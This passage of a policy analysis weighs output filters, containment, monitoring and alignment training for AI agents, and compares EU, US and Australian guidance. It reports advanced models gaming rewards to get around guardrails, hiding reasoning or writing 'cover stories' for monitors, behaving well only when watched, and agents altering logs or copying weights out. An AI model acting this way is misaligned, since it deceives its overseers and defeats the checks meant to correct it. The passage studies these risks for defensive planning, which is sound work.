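Harm through text may be rare but enormous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's advice adds a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. That risk alone makes B $10 million. If A is $2 million, the filter leaves an expected loss of $6 million and the egress rule leaves $10.2 million. No sandbox can reduce the loss from the model's advice. A filter on the laboratory's servers also covers customers who would switch a sandbox off.

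Filters are becoming faster to test as well. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with the people who had entered the company's rewards program between April and September 2026. The comparison covered eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human attack in 23 of the 24 pairs and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the program, and a company that finds weaknesses sooner can start fixing them sooner.

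The main objection is that attackers can automate too. If a better filter halves each attempt's chance of success but automation quadruples the number of attempts, the expected loss doubles. Suspending accounts that keep trying helps only partly, since attackers can use many accounts.

Each added filter may also help less than the one before. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which different models made more similar errors as they became more capable, and in which models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves. A classifier built from the same model as the agent it checks may therefore tend to agree with that agent. Yang's results are consistent with this, although his judges came from more than one company. Extra effort on filters should go first to ones that use a different method or different training data.

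### The case for monitoring and alignment training

Filters and boundaries both depend on someone putting them in the right place. A well-trained model is less likely to attack a stranger's computer even when a tester has mistakenly left the internet connection open. Monitoring can reveal unknown gaps and reduce the harm from successful attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency* models the expected time that a system stays compromised as the probability of compromise divided by the rate of repair. If the probability is 10% and repairs take ten days on average, the expected time is one day. Cutting the average repair time to two days reduces the expected time to 0.2 days, even though attacks succeed just as often.

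By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for worrying behavior by people or models. It also aims to investigate misuse automatically across many users by then, starting with cyberattacks. A filter that judges one answer at a time can miss a pattern that spans many users.

The objection comes from the same staff who doubt containment. According to Mills, they say that reinforcement learning makes capable models better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails. They also say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

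Monitors that watch actions and network traffic are less exposed to this problem, provided the agent cannot alter the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend isolating agents so they cannot write to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems that check one another. Such monitoring depends on containment, so it cannot replace containment.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines alignment training's version of the shared-failure problem. Several training methods offer much more protection than one only if they fail in different circumstances. For example, two methods that reward good behavior under observation would both fail with a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching.

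The benefit of more work on alignment is also hard to judge. Anthropic checked a sample of its later-stage training data against Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. This was a sensible use of the rule about additional effort, since even a sound check can add nothing to the existing ones.

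### What pulls effort toward one side

Laboratories may favor filtering outputs over containing agents because filtering failures and their fixes are easier to see. A journalist can post a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to make a poison, and the company can show that it fixed the problem by asking the same question again. An open network route has no visible effect until an agent uses it. This bias is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured its effect on budgets.

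Safety policies can also favor filtering, because they often tie particular safeguards to catastrophic misuse. Under Anthropic's roadmap, models that can help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons will have safeguards at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers. If a model passes the next weapons threshold, the company will extend protections at least that strong to more kinds of use. The team that runs those classifiers can point to this written minimum when it asks for staff. For sabotage by Anthropic's own models, the roadmap relies on alignment assessments and monitoring, and it describes most of the company's security work as protection for model weights and training.

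A capability threshold can also shift effort to earlier stages of development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI determined that its Astra system might have reached a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused some work, added monitoring, and introduced security and alignment safeguards earlier in development. It is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains these thresholds and mostly dates from 2023.

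Business customers mostly push for containment, and they often ask Anthropic how to secure the connectors that link Claude to other software. But they also want agents with wide access, since those do more work. In the economic model in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a company that uses AI more widely also spends more on security, but only enough to keep the probability of a breach the same. Higher spending on containment may therefore mean that agents have more access, not necessarily that they are safer.

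Who bears the loss may matter most. In the earlier case, A is $2 million and B is $1 million. If the laboratory pays for all of B but only a quarter of A, or $500,000, because outsiders suffer the rest, its own remaining losses are $750,000 with the filter and $1.05 million with the rule, so it buys the filter. Total remaining losses, including those of outsiders, are $1.5 million with the filter and $1.2 million with the rule. The laboratory's choice therefore costs society $300,000 a year, even though no one at the company has made an error.

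*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses. It assumes that the supplier is not liable for accidents because it does not fully control how the businesses use the model. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that official US guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does include coordinating with affected parties, but companies can ignore it.

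Insurance could make the company bear some of the loss again. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that companies register promises that their agents will not break particular rules. An insurer could check a promise that an agent contacts only listed addresses more easily than a promise that it never gives dangerous advice, so this kind of insurance might encourage containment. Ordinary insurance is less certain to help. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites legal research on exclusions and on policies that do not state whether they cover harm by agents.

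### What governments ask for

The main EU text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the binding AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for these models was due to begin on August 2, 2026.

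In the United States, NIST, the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in October 2026. Its definition of a "super intelligence agent" is broader than the title suggests and covers systems that use a generative model and tools to pursue a goal on their own. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the five-country guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May.

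| Publisher | Filtering | Containment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Input and output filters are one example of a suitable safeguard | Sandboxes to stop a model copying itself out, or an equivalent measure | Intrusion detection on all networks and devices |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Not among the ten headline practices | Technical controls, and a check of containment before agents resume work | Watch for unexpected activity, and secure the monitors |
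| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Injection filters and input checks, as partial protection | Minimum permissions, isolation, and human approval for risky network access | Continuous, including internal processes |

The EU code is stricter about sandboxes than about filters. It includes filtering in an open list of examples, whereas a company that does not use sandboxes must achieve the same aim another way. That aim is only to keep a model from copying its own weights out of the company, and a sandbox that does this may still let an agent attack someone else's website. The security requirements also do not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, although a less capable agent can still delete a customer's files.

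The code's wider duties may fill part of this gap. Companies must keep four kinds of risk acceptable, including loss of control and large-scale cyberattacks, but can choose how. They generally have to measure these risks in tiers based on what a model can do. An agent's access can grow without the model reaching a new tier, but giving a model more tools can require the company to update its risk report.

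The US practices focus heavily on containment and monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. They deal mainly with training and evaluation, and they define a control incident as one in which an agent takes actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told it to take. This definition excludes cases where an agent obeys an attacker's planted instruction, so the practices offer less help with a customer's email assistant.

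The five-country guidance is the most useful of the three for companies that deploy agents. Under it, the system's designers and operators, never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks. Their conclusion, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, puts "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains."

NIST's other work on agents is less complete. In August 2025 it announced plans to adapt existing federal security controls to AI systems, including agents (Waters, 2025, *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*). In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure agents (Federal Register, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and decide what they may do, which is part of containment. NIST's draft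 catalog of attacks and defenses, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), now concentrates on agents and is open for comment until December 18 (NIST, 2026). A shared catalog would let companies describe their controls in the same terms, but they would still have to decide how much effort to put into each.
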